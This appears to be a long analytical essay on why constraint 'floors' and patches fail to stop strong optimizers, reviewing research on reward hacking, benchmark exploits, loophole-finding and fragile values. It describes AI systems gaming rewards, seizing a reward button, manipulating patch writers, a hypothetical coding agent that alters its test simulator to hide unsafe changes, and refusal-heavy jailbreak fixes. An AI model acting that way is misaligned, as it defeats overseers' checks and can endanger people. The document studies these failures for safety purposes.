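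Armstrong hoped that the same approach could also lead an AI with enough examples to infer restrictions very unlike any it had been given, such as not imprisoning small children. He didn't claim to know whether this would work. One of his worries was that the AI might learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that neural networks often generalize well to new examples, perhaps because they learn simple models. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colors, so a network might learn it without special effort. Someone replied that this helps only when the rule people want is also the simplest one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from button presses, and an AI that learns this has a reason to seize the button.

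Another commenter thought the example was unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather yells at them for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is acceptable. The commenter also argued that engineers know their systems well enough to write a fairly general patch or fix the underlying model. The reply was that the vases were meant to illustrate the problem, not to show what real patches look like. A current language model would presumably generalize about vases as well as the child does.

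A harder problem for Armstrong's proposal is that people write a patch only after noticing a bad plan. Every patch therefore fits both the rule "avoid harmful plans" and the rule "avoid plans that people will notice and object to". People can't distinguish the two rules by adding more patches of the same kind. They would need examples of harm that nobody noticed at the time, perhaps from audits carried out years later.

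### Changing the objective at intervals

Designers can also replace the objective while a system is running. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot drives every attribute missing from its objective down to its lower bound. They extend the model so that a human checks on the robot at regular intervals, when the human can leave the objective alone, replace it or switch the robot off.

This guarantees nothing by itself. Between two checks, the robot might destroy a huge amount of something people care about to gain a tiny amount of something in its objective. If the human has to prepare for the worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

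The results improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to gain as much as possible of the attributes in its objective. The human should then choose as objectives the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the human's utility and C measures the use of resources. This ratio is roughly how much utility a little more of the available resources would add if the robot spent it on attribute i. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, anything an efficient robot does to increase this objective also increases the human's true utility. If the human updates the objective before the robot leaves that neighborhood, utility keeps rising.

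Their content recommendation system shows how the timing matters. Suppose ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and content diversity and community well-being start at 7. The squares of these levels add up to 100, the most the system can use, and the levels themselves add up to a total utility of 16. Each attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/2 and the other two have 1/14. The human therefore tells the system to maximize revenue plus engagement.

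Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement equally and takes equally from the other two attributes. This helps at first, and total utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. Pursuing the same objective further does harm. If the human intervenes late, when revenue and engagement are at 6, the total has fallen to 19.5. At 7 it is back to 16, and if nobody ever intervenes it ends at 14.1.

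Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best state if the robot can hold all unmentioned attributes constant. At each check, the human tells the robot to trade off the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. In the example, the robot first balances revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5, and then does the same with engagement and well-being.

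These guarantees depend on several conditions. Utility and the resource constraint must be smooth and well-behaved, and the robot must move slowly relative to how often the human checks. The human must know which attributes matter most at each point, and the robot must not interfere with the updates. The human also sees the true level of every attribute, so nothing like the scripted phone calls can happen in the model.

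### Ten repairs by automated researchers

There is now good evidence that people can repair many faults in current language models, and that AI agents can do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tried each with about 30 minutes of training, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

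The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if any benchmark score failed to improve. Chen and colleagues also, in effect, set a floor on capability by rejecting any method that clearly made the model worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents succeeded on all ten problems. In every case, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing reduced the bad behavior in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations to provoke misbehavior. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

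Anthropic, where some of the work took place, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

#### One benchmark wasn't enough

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their repairs resembled Dantzig's cap on bouillon. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, they closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks they hadn't seen, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12 percent).

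Chen and colleagues repeated this test with jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and all three improved results on their own. But each team's best method made almost no difference, on average, to results on the other benchmarks.

Jailbreaks also have an easy but undesirable fix, which is to train the model to refuse nearly everything. Chen and colleagues required the model to keep answering at least 58 percent of harmless requests, and some of the rejected methods left it answering only 6 percent. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95 percent of the gap, while those that passed closed 43 percent. Without this minimum, the agents' scores would have favored a model that was safe mostly because it refused nearly everything.

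Fixing one kind of misbehavior can also worsen another, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten problems together in a test on a much stronger model. This model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, so Petri no longer served as an independent test.

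#### Did anyone test the repairs under stronger optimization?

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such training can make behavior worse, as it did in the gaming experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

The tests on larger models also don't show whether a repaired model stays repaired as it becomes more capable. Each larger model went through the same training, so the tests show only that the method works at those sizes. The repaired models also weren't searching for ways around the repairs, whereas an optimizer searches for ways around a welfare floor that keeps it from a higher score.

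Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. This describes the evidence fairly, because the agents worked on problems that people had already noticed and learned to measure with benchmarks.

### Repairs that something tries to get around

Other researchers have tested repairs by looking for a new exploit after each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, report the best results. They built BenchJack, an automated tool that searches benchmarks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It got near-perfect scores this way on nine of ten popular benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, a nine-line file is enough to mark every test as passed.

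Wang and colleagues then alternated between using BenchJack to find flaws and patching them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. Two benchmarks were free of known exploits within three rounds. This is real progress, though a different attacker might still find exploits.

Benchmarks are relatively easy to patch because their designers control the scoring program, and one change can exclude many exploits at once. For example, running the SWE-bench tests where the model's files can't affect the reported results would block the nine-line file and many similar tricks.

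Open-ended writing is harder to protect. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer medical questions, using rubrics that another model writes. Each rubric lists things an answer should include or avoid, with points for each. Before training, an attacker model reads the rubric and tries to write a useless answer that still earns a high score. For comparison, it also answers the question honestly with the rubric hidden from it. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the other by a clear margin, the system adds criteria that favor the honest one and tries again, at most twice.

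In one task, the model had to decide whether to prescribe blood thinners to an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who had fallen several times. The original rubric gave full credit to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk or recommended a low dose without justification. After the repair, the average reward for the model's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

During training, the attacker found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases, but the exploits gained less. Before repair, the useless answer beat the honest one by an average of 0.43 points, and afterwards by 0.01. This average includes only adopted repairs, and the system adopted a repair only if the attacker's lead shrank, so the typical attempt probably achieved less. Still, adding the attacker raised the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark from 0.506 to 0.533, so patches can be worthwhile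 even when there is always another exploit.

Repairs to reward models show a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Developers can collect fresh ratings during training and update the reward model with them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) predicts that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, with an update in each, improves the true score by

βd log k,

where d measures how far training moves the model from its starting point and β is a constant. By this formula, going from 10 rounds to 100 helps only as much as going from 1 to 10. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions and must fail for very large k. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated the problem.

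The least encouraging results come from simulated laws and regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to achieve the best outcome they could under a set of written rules, such as getting a traveler to a destination as cheaply as possible. Nobody told the models to look for loopholes. Whenever a model exploited one, the system added a patch to the rules, and strategies that violated a patch earned no reward.

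In 32 settings based on real regulations, the models rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these settings. The models generally reached their highest scores early but kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches banned a strategy's wording but not its mechanism, so later strategies did much the same thing in language that complied with the patch. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the models eventually found.

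Language models wrote the patches and judged the strategies, so skilled human regulators might do better. The simulated institutions are also much simpler than real ones. But in the setting based on American drug patents, the order of the patches partly matched the order of real reforms. The first patch stopped drug companies from repeatedly delaying a generic competitor's approval by 30 months, a change Congress made in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress still hasn't passed. In the simulation, each patch took effect in the next round of training.

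## Why many floors together can still leave a bad outcome

Designers don't have to add constraints one at a time. They could write dozens of floors before switching the AI on, in the hope that any plan that cheats people of one good will breach the floor under another. A short argument suggests that this can still fail:

1. A new floor removes only the plans that violate it.
2. A family of degenerate plans, which meet every stated requirement but lack most of what the designers wanted, therefore survives as long as one member of the family meets every floor.
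3. If that member scores higher than every other plan that meets the floors, a strong enough optimizer will find it and choose it.

Suppose the caretaker has a machine that produces intense pleasure and plans to keep a person on it 24 hours a day. The designers set daily floors of half an hour of lessons, half an hour of conversation with a friend, 15 minutes of making decisions and 45 minutes of exercise. These floors rule out the original plan, so the caretaker switches to 22 hours on the machine and two hours of the required activities. If the designers add half an hour of play, the person still spends 21.5 hours on the machine. Each floor rules out some of the plans that keep the person there most of the day but leaves others available.

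*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that works on software for an electricity grid. The agent earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds so that the grid shuts down less often. The tests should catch this, but the agent also changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This plan satisfies both requirements and could cause a catastrophic blackout.

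### What a complete list of floors guarantees

Floors do protect people under some conditions. Suppose a person's welfare W depends on the goods s₁, …, sₙ, and more of any good never makes the person worse off. The designers put a floor mᵢ under every good and measure each good correctly. Then every plan that meets the floors satisfies

W(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ W(m₁, …, mₙ).

If we start with a life in which every good is exactly at its floor and raise the goods one at a time to their levels in the plan, no step lowers welfare. The person therefore ends up at least as well off as at the start.

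The proof doesn't depend on the objective or on how clever the optimizer is. Unlike a ban on a particular drug, it also covers plans nobody has thought of yet.

In the caretaker's world with 100 units, play fell to zero because it had no floor. Adding a fifth floor, of 10 units for play, changes the best plan to 50 units of pleasure and 10 of everything else. Pleasure doesn't need a floor here because the caretaker already produces as much of it as it can.

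Designers can keep the assumption that more is never worse, even though too much salt is bad for people, by treating the avoidance of a harm as a good in its own right. A limit on salt then becomes a floor under freedom from salt poisoning. On this view, Dantzig got 200 bouillon cubes because his list lacked that floor.

If a plan meets every floor and people still end up badly off, the list must have left something out, a measure must be false, or the floors must be too low. Scripted phone calls are a case of a false measure. The machine would be a case of floors set too low if the lessons and conversations were real and the list were complete.

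#### How much the designers need to know

Marklund and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion about designers who try to specify a safe objective. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect version of the designer's preferences. For its performance to stay above a safety threshold, the designer has to supply at least

D / p

bits of information. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

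The designer also needs backups in case the first safe outcome is unreachable. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer must list about a million of them to have a good chance of including one the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

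Their theorem assumes that an agent that learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about any other. Floors rely on the opposite assumption. Someone who knows that a life with 10 units of friendship is acceptable also knows that the same life with 11 units is acceptable. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number of bits could still be enormous. But they still assume that the agent can't infer the value of one group from the value of another, and they leave other kinds of generalization for future work.

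So the bound doesn't apply to designers who know all the goods and know that welfare rises with each. Real designers are somewhere between these and the designers it does apply to, since they know that friendship is good but may not have thought of play.

### Can one bad plan meet every floor?

By definition, a floor removes only the plans that violate it, so the first premise holds. The second premise needs more care, because a degenerate family survives only if a single plan in it meets every floor, not if different plans meet different floors.

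Suppose a caretaker considers keeping people sedated, at any dose from 0 to 10. One floor requires that people can pass the knowledge test, which they can do only at doses of 3 or below. A second floor requires relief from pain, and sedation alone provides enough only at doses of 5 or above. No dose meets both floors, so the caretaker can't rely on sedation alone and has to treat the pain some other way.

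Adding floors can also catch far more bad plans if the floors' measures make independent mistakes. Suppose each measure wrongly passes one degenerate plan in a thousand. Four floors together then pass only one in a trillion. A plan that consists of 50 yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 quadrillion versions, so if nearly all of them are degenerate, about 1,100 will pass all four floors. With six floors, the expected number drops to about 0.001.

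But the mistakes probably won't be independent. If one database stores every score, a plan that falsifies the database can get past sixty floors as easily as six. If the same language model scores every floor, they may all miss the same problems. The designers gain much less from a long list of floors than from a few that a plan would have to get around in completely different ways.

An optimizer may also find plans that weren't in the original family. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

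#### Will the optimizer find it?

The third premise can fail because another plan is better than the degenerate one. For example, if pleasure fades after an hour on the machine, a varied day with friends may produce more pleasure in total. In the earlier example where health multiplied pleasure, the caretaker raised health far above its floor because doing so produced more pleasure.

The optimizer may also fail to find its best plan. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, can stall near a mediocre output and take a long time to reach the best one.

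An optimizer's failure to find the worst degenerate plan isn't a dependable safeguard, because training can still stall near another harmful output. This can happen if that output earns more reward than the model's initial average, even if a good output would earn more.

Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues study, an agent that acts randomly is safe, but becomes dangerous as it gets competent. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over, so it can't do much good or harm. A caretaker may likewise be safe only until it finds a way to meet every floor without protecting the welfare behind it. Yudkowsky's AI was safe in this way while it was still taking out the garbage.

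### One missing good

A good outside the objective falls to its floor, or as low as it can go if it has no floor. The damage depends on how low that is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the damage has no limit.

By their Theorem 2, for any level of utility u, however low, a robot that maximizes an incomplete objective will end up at u or below if even one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound. The theorem requires that for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, where C measures resource use and U is human utility. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u.

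The proof works like this:

1. Consider all the possible states with utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of them has the highest score on the robot's objective.
2. Starting from that state, lower the unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. The robot's score goes up.
3. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so it must be outside the set and have utility below u.
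4. The robot's best state scores at least as high as the new one, so its utility is also below u.

The second step lowers the unmentioned attribute, so that attribute's lower bound must be low enough to leave room. The other lower bounds can stay fixed throughout. Putting a floor under a good raises its lower bound, so designers could protect 99 goods this way and people's welfare could still fall without limit as the hundredth declines.

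#### How play ruins the total

Suppose the only goods are pleasure, friendship and play. Providing any one of them at level x uses 2ˣ units of resources, 24 units are available, and welfare is the sum of the three levels. The best plan sets each good to 3, for a total welfare of 9.

Suppose the caretaker maximizes pleasure with a floor of 3 under friendship and no floor under play. Levels can be negative. A negative level of play might mean a life so monotonous that it is worse than one that merely lacks games. The table shows the outcome for different lowest possible levels of play.

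| Lowest possible play | Pleasure | Friendship | Play | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3 | 0 | 6.9 |
| −10 | 4.0 | 3 | −10 | −3.0 |
| −100 | 4.0 | 3 | −100 | −93.0 |

Lowering play from 0 to −100 increases pleasure by less than 0.1. The caretaker still does it, because its objective gives play no weight. A floor of 3 for play would bring every good to 3, the best possible result.

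Diminishing returns are one reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if utility and resource use can each be split into one term per attribute, every attribute uses at least a fixed minimum of resources per unit, and the utility gained from spending more resources on an attribute falls toward zero as the attribute grows. The first two conditions are fairly restrictive, but diminishing returns are common.

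#### Neth's criticism

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds the original model valuable but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when optimization does harm. One problem is that Theorem 2 predicts disaster only if some lower bound is very low, and in reality it might not be.

In Neth's example, the goods are happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. Each level x again uses 2ˣ units, and there are 20 units. If both goods start at 2, an optimizer that cares only about happiness eventually raises it to about 4.25 and lowers beauty to zero. The total increases from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds. "The lower bound rescues us," Neth writes. If both goods had started at 3, the total would have fallen from 6 to 4.25. This objection is encouraging for designers because floors raise lower bounds.

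Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state has utility below −1, then requiring utility of at least −1 excludes none of the states allowed by the resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The set of allowed states extends downward forever, so it isn't compact. But optimizing for the wrong thing can be harmful even if there's a limit to the harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

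- Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. An optimizer that settles on a state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum then can't have reached a best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The optimizer then eventually makes things worse than if it had done nothing.

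Actual Balance is easier to check against a real proposal. Suppose people start with 20 units of pleasure and 16 each of knowledge, friendship, autonomy, health and play, and play has no floor. If no amount of pleasure could make up for losing play entirely, Actual Balance holds and the caretaker will leave people worse off. If people would happily give up play for more pleasure, the missing floor may do no harm.

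These results describe where optimization eventually leads, but not how quickly. Neth also acknowledges that pursuing an incomplete objective may help at first, which makes the later harm harder to anticipate.

#### Floors at today's levels

Designers could set each floor at the level people have now. If the list is complete and the measures are accurate, no plan that meets the floors can make people worse off than they are today. The floors also can't conflict at the start, because the present world meets them all. At the starting levels above, floors of 16 use 80 units and leave 20 for pleasure, so the caretaker has to keep things as they are until it finds more resources or a more efficient way to provide something.

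Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result. If the robot keeps all the attributes missing from its objective at their current levels, and the objective correctly values changes in the others, any increase in the objective makes the human better off. Floors are slightly more flexible because they let the missing attributes rise.

Even with many floors, designers can't protect a good they haven't thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Neth argues that doing well on all of several proxies is better than relying on one, but that the whole set can still miss something nobody knows how to measure.

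### People and years that the floors leave out

Neth points out that each attribute in these models could be the well-being of a different person, rather than a good like friendship. A person left out of both the objective and the floors then ends up at the lowest possible level, like play. So the objective and the floors together have to cover people and times as well as goods.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, live in the caretaker's world. A unit of friendship takes 1 unit of resources for sociable Ana and 2 for shy Ben, so giving each of them 10 units of friendship takes 30 units of resources. If the floor applies only to their average, the caretaker can give Ana 20 units of friendship and Ben none. That takes 20 units of resources and leaves 10 more for pleasure.

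When there are several goods, floors on averages can leave everybody badly off. Suppose four people must average at least 10 units each of knowledge, friendship, autonomy and play. One person gets 40 units of knowledge, another gets 40 of friendship, a third gets 40 of autonomy, and the fourth gets 40 of play. Every average is exactly 10, but each person lacks three of the four goods.

The same thing can happen within one life. If the floors apply to lifetime averages, someone could spend childhood studying alone, have many friends in early adulthood, play games only in old age, and still meet every floor. Yearly floors prevent this, but a person could still have friends and games every year without ever playing with a friend. If playing together is valuable in itself, the list omits another good. Five goods form 10 pairs and 20 goods form 190, though most pairs may not matter.

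Combinations of features are easy to miss when the future is uncertain. Neth suggests representing an uncertain future by the expected level of each feature, but acknowledges that people may also care about how the features combine. For example, a coin toss that gives someone either both health and friends or neither has the same expected levels as a toss that gives them just one of the two.

#### Who counts as a person with a floor

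If a rule requires everyone alive to have at least 10 units of each of four protected goods, caring for two people takes 80 of the caretaker's 100 units and leaves 20 for pleasure. Caring for one person takes 40 and leaves 60, so a caretaker whose objective is total pleasure gains 40 units by having only one person to look after. The rule doesn't prevent this because it covers only people who are alive. It would still be met if the other person died or had never been born, or if nobody were left.

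The designers can deal with deaths by requiring that everyone now alive gets the care they need to survive. Births are more difficult because philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a happy person is bad for anyone, and because a minimum number of births would interfere with people's choices about having children.

If the floors protect only people who are alive when the AI starts, the caretaker could exhaust the soil that people born later will need, as long as the current population has enough to eat. Similarly, if the floors last only ten years, a pleasure-maximizing caretaker has no reason in the tenth year to train doctors who would start work in the eleventh, unless training them would produce pleasure that it counts.

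These gaps are easier to close than missing goods, because one rule can require at least 10 units of friendship for every person in every year, including people and years the designers never pictured. There is no equally simple way to cover every good, because nobody has a short, exact definition of what is good for people.

### When the values are almost right

Perhaps an AI trained to share human values would need few floors or none. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how similar its values would have to be. In their model, researchers deploy an agent once its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and the agent then optimizes the world with increasing power. Its values count as catastrophic if this increasingly powerful optimization must eventually bring expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever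 the method of optimization.

They give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. The humans' values and the agent's are as follows:

| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four settings, but it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic value function exists whenever the test allows disagreement about even one state. In a larger railway with millions of settings, that one state could be a tiny share of the total.

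The test can be looser if many states are perfect, because an agent with catastrophic values has to be wrong about all of them and about a terrible state too. For example, if 99 states out of 1,000 are perfect and the others vary in value, such an agent has to be wrong about at least 100 states.

#### A narrow spike

Their Theorem 5.1 covers worlds that vary continuously. An agent passes the test if its values differ from human values by more than α in less than a share β of sampled states. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value function passes. To construct one, Cross and colleagues take the human value function and add a spike, narrow enough to pass the test, at one of the worst states, so that the agent ranks that state highest. They also make smaller changes so that the function covers the full range of values.

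Random testing is unlikely to find such a spike. If the spike covers a billionth of all states, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it. An optimizer powerful enough to find the state the agent ranks highest will still reach the spike.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) helps explain this with a bound on how much a decision-maker can lose by optimizing an estimate of the true value. The bound depends partly on the largest overestimate of any option's value. A low average error therefore doesn't protect the decision-maker if one terrible option has a very high estimate.

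True floors can block a spike like this. On the railway, a rule against collisions rules out the crash, and the agent then sends both trains straight ahead, as the humans wanted. But a faulty sensor that misses one kind of collision would put a spike in the floor's own measure. The rule would then help only if the agent's mistaken values and the sensor's fault involved different kinds of collision.

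#### The wrong exchange rates

An agent can also want more of every good and still make the wrong trade-offs between them. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that wants to serve more meals and make customers more satisfied. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The agent might maximize meals and give up satisfaction entirely, even though more satisfaction always counts as an improvement under its objective.

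Their Theorem 6.1 gives the exact condition for this kind of failure when the possible levels of the goods are bounded. A state is efficient if increasing any good requires reducing another. There are objectives that increase with every good but drive human value to η or below if and only if some efficient state has a human value of η or less. An agent that trades goods off at different rates than humans do can therefore choose the efficient state that humans value least.

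Suppose the restaurant can achieve any combination of n for meals and s for satisfaction with n² + s² ≤ 100, where neither can go below zero. People value the result at n + 4s. The best efficient point is worth about 41.2, while the worst, with 10 for meals and 0 for satisfaction, is worth 10.

True floors of 5 under both goods exclude that point. The worst efficient plan that remains has about 8.7 for meals and 5 for satisfaction, and is worth 28.7. The floors also exclude the best point, which has only about 2.4 for meals, so the highest possible value is now 39.6. The floors therefore make the best outcome slightly worse and the worst outcome much better. Even an inefficient plan would be worth at least 5 + 4 × 5 = 25.

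Cross and colleagues also ask when wrong exchange rates could lead to the lowest possible human value. This requires a state that, ignoring ties, is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other possible state. They consider this possible but unnatural. Ordinarily, an agent with the wrong exchange rates at least avoids forgoing goods it could provide without giving up others.

#### Existence and likelihood

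Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic value functions exist. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to match human values well. To calculate the chance of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Training may favor simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the system doing the learning.

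An earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), has a similar limitation. It calls an objective hackable if even one change that improves its score could make the true result worse. By that standard, an objective must meet very demanding requirements to be safe to optimize. But the paper acknowledges that the definition is strict and that a hackable objective might still be safe with limited optimization.

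The proofs are therefore a good reason not to rely on a test that measures only how often an agent agrees with people. They don't show that an agent that passes is probably dangerous. Floors on well-measured goods would be useful in either case, as long as they can all be met together.

### When floors conflict

Higher floors make the guarantee stronger, but the caretaker has only 100 units. With five floors of 10, it has 50 left for pleasure. Five floors of 20 use all 100 and leave nothing for pleasure. Five floors of 25 would take 125 units, so no plan meets them.

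A longer list makes this worse. If a fixed budget of 100 units is split equally among 5 goods, each floor can be at most 20, but with 20 goods each can be at most 5. Designers who add missing goods to the list may therefore have to lower all the floors.

If the floors can't all be met, the result depends on how the designers told the caretaker to handle a shortfall. Suppose the caretaker has 100 units and all five floors are set at 25. A caretaker that tries to meet as many floors as possible gives 25 units to each of four goods and nothing to the fifth. One that tries to minimize the largest shortfall gives 20 units to each. The first rule, like the poverty headcount, gives no credit for partial progress.

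More resources can't resolve some conflicts between floors. A man may refuse an operation he needs to stay above the health floor. If respecting his refusal is part of the autonomy floor, a caretaker can't satisfy both. Friendship depends on somebody else's choice, so a caretaker can't guarantee everyone a real friend without sometimes interfering with people who would rather not be that friend.

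The caretaker might resolve the conflict over the operation by persuading the man to want it. A good doctor might do the same, but the persuasion could also be manipulation that leaves his autonomy score unchanged. The designers could instead resolve the conflict by ranking the floors or suspending one in emergencies. But an emergency exception gives the caretaker a reason to classify more situations as emergencies whenever that would leave more resources for pleasure.

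Conflicts over resources may become less serious as AI makes people richer. With 1,000 units, five floors of 25 would still leave 875 for pleasure. But the designers would have to raise the floors, because a caretaker with floors of 10 would put the extra 900 units into pleasure.

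## How good a life at every minimum is

The caretaker has 100 units to allocate and five floors of 10 to meet, and it gives a person 50 units of pleasure and 10 each of knowledge, friendship, autonomy, health and play. If every unit is real, with no scripted phone calls, whether this life is bad depends on how its goods add up to well-being, and the main theories differ greatly on that.

### Four ways to spend 100 units

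The table compares this plan with three others. A caretaker without floors spends everything on pleasure, and one with four floors leaves out play. The third plan, an equal split of resources, is a useful comparison, though a pleasure maximizer wouldn't choose it. Each of the last three rows scores the plans in a different way.

| | No floors | Four floors | Five floors | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
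| Units of pleasure | 100 | 60 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Units each of knowledge, friendship, autonomy and health | 0 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Units of play | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Score: pleasure alone | 100 | 60 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Score: sum of square roots | 10 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Score: geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 13.1 | 16.7 |

For a hedonist, only pleasure counts, and each floor takes 10 units away from it, so the plan without floors is best and the equal split is worst.

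The sum of square roots represents an objective list theory on which all six goods count equally and each has diminishing returns. The first 10 units of play add 3.2 points, while cutting pleasure from 60 to 50 subtracts only 0.7. On this theory, goods can partly replace one another, so a life without play can still be fairly good.

The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six amounts. It represents the view that every good is essential, so no amount of the others makes up for a complete lack of one. The plan with four floors includes no play, so it scores zero, which is no better than having no floors.

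The rankings reverse because the theories differ on how much an extra unit of pleasure is worth when the person already has plenty. Each of the four plans contains 100 units of goods in total, so someone who just added up the units would find them equally good.

Boundary-hugging does only moderate harm here, even on the theories that count every good. The plan with five floors achieves 93 percent of the maximum sum of square roots and 78 percent of the maximum geometric mean. With 1,000 units and the same floors, all the extra units go to pleasure, and these figures fall to 60 percent and 13 percent. The person is still better off than before on every theory, since even the geometric mean rises from 13.1 to 21.4, but an equal split would have raised it to 166.7.

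### What philosophers mean by enough

Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article "Equality as a Moral Ideal" is the usual starting point for the ethics of thresholds. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough money, a kind of view philosophers call sufficientarianism. If everyone had enough, it wouldn't matter in itself that some people had more than others. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* explains that, for Frankfurt, when inequality seems to harm someone, the harm comes from that person having too little in absolute terms.

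Frankfurt used "enough" to mean an amount a person could reasonably be content with, which is well above what makes life barely tolerable. A designer who sets floors just high enough to prevent misery therefore uses a lower standard than Frankfurt's.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, applies the idea to welfare instead of money. He imagines a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people in Beverly Hills, which raises their welfare from 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, which raises theirs from 90 to 92. Many philosophers think benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but Crisp finds it absurd to favor the ten for that reason. He concludes that priority for the worse off must stop at some level of welfare.

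Crisp sets the threshold where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling compassion. He suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and a group is at 26. Crisp accepts that raising the one person to 24 takes priority over raising everyone in the group to 100.

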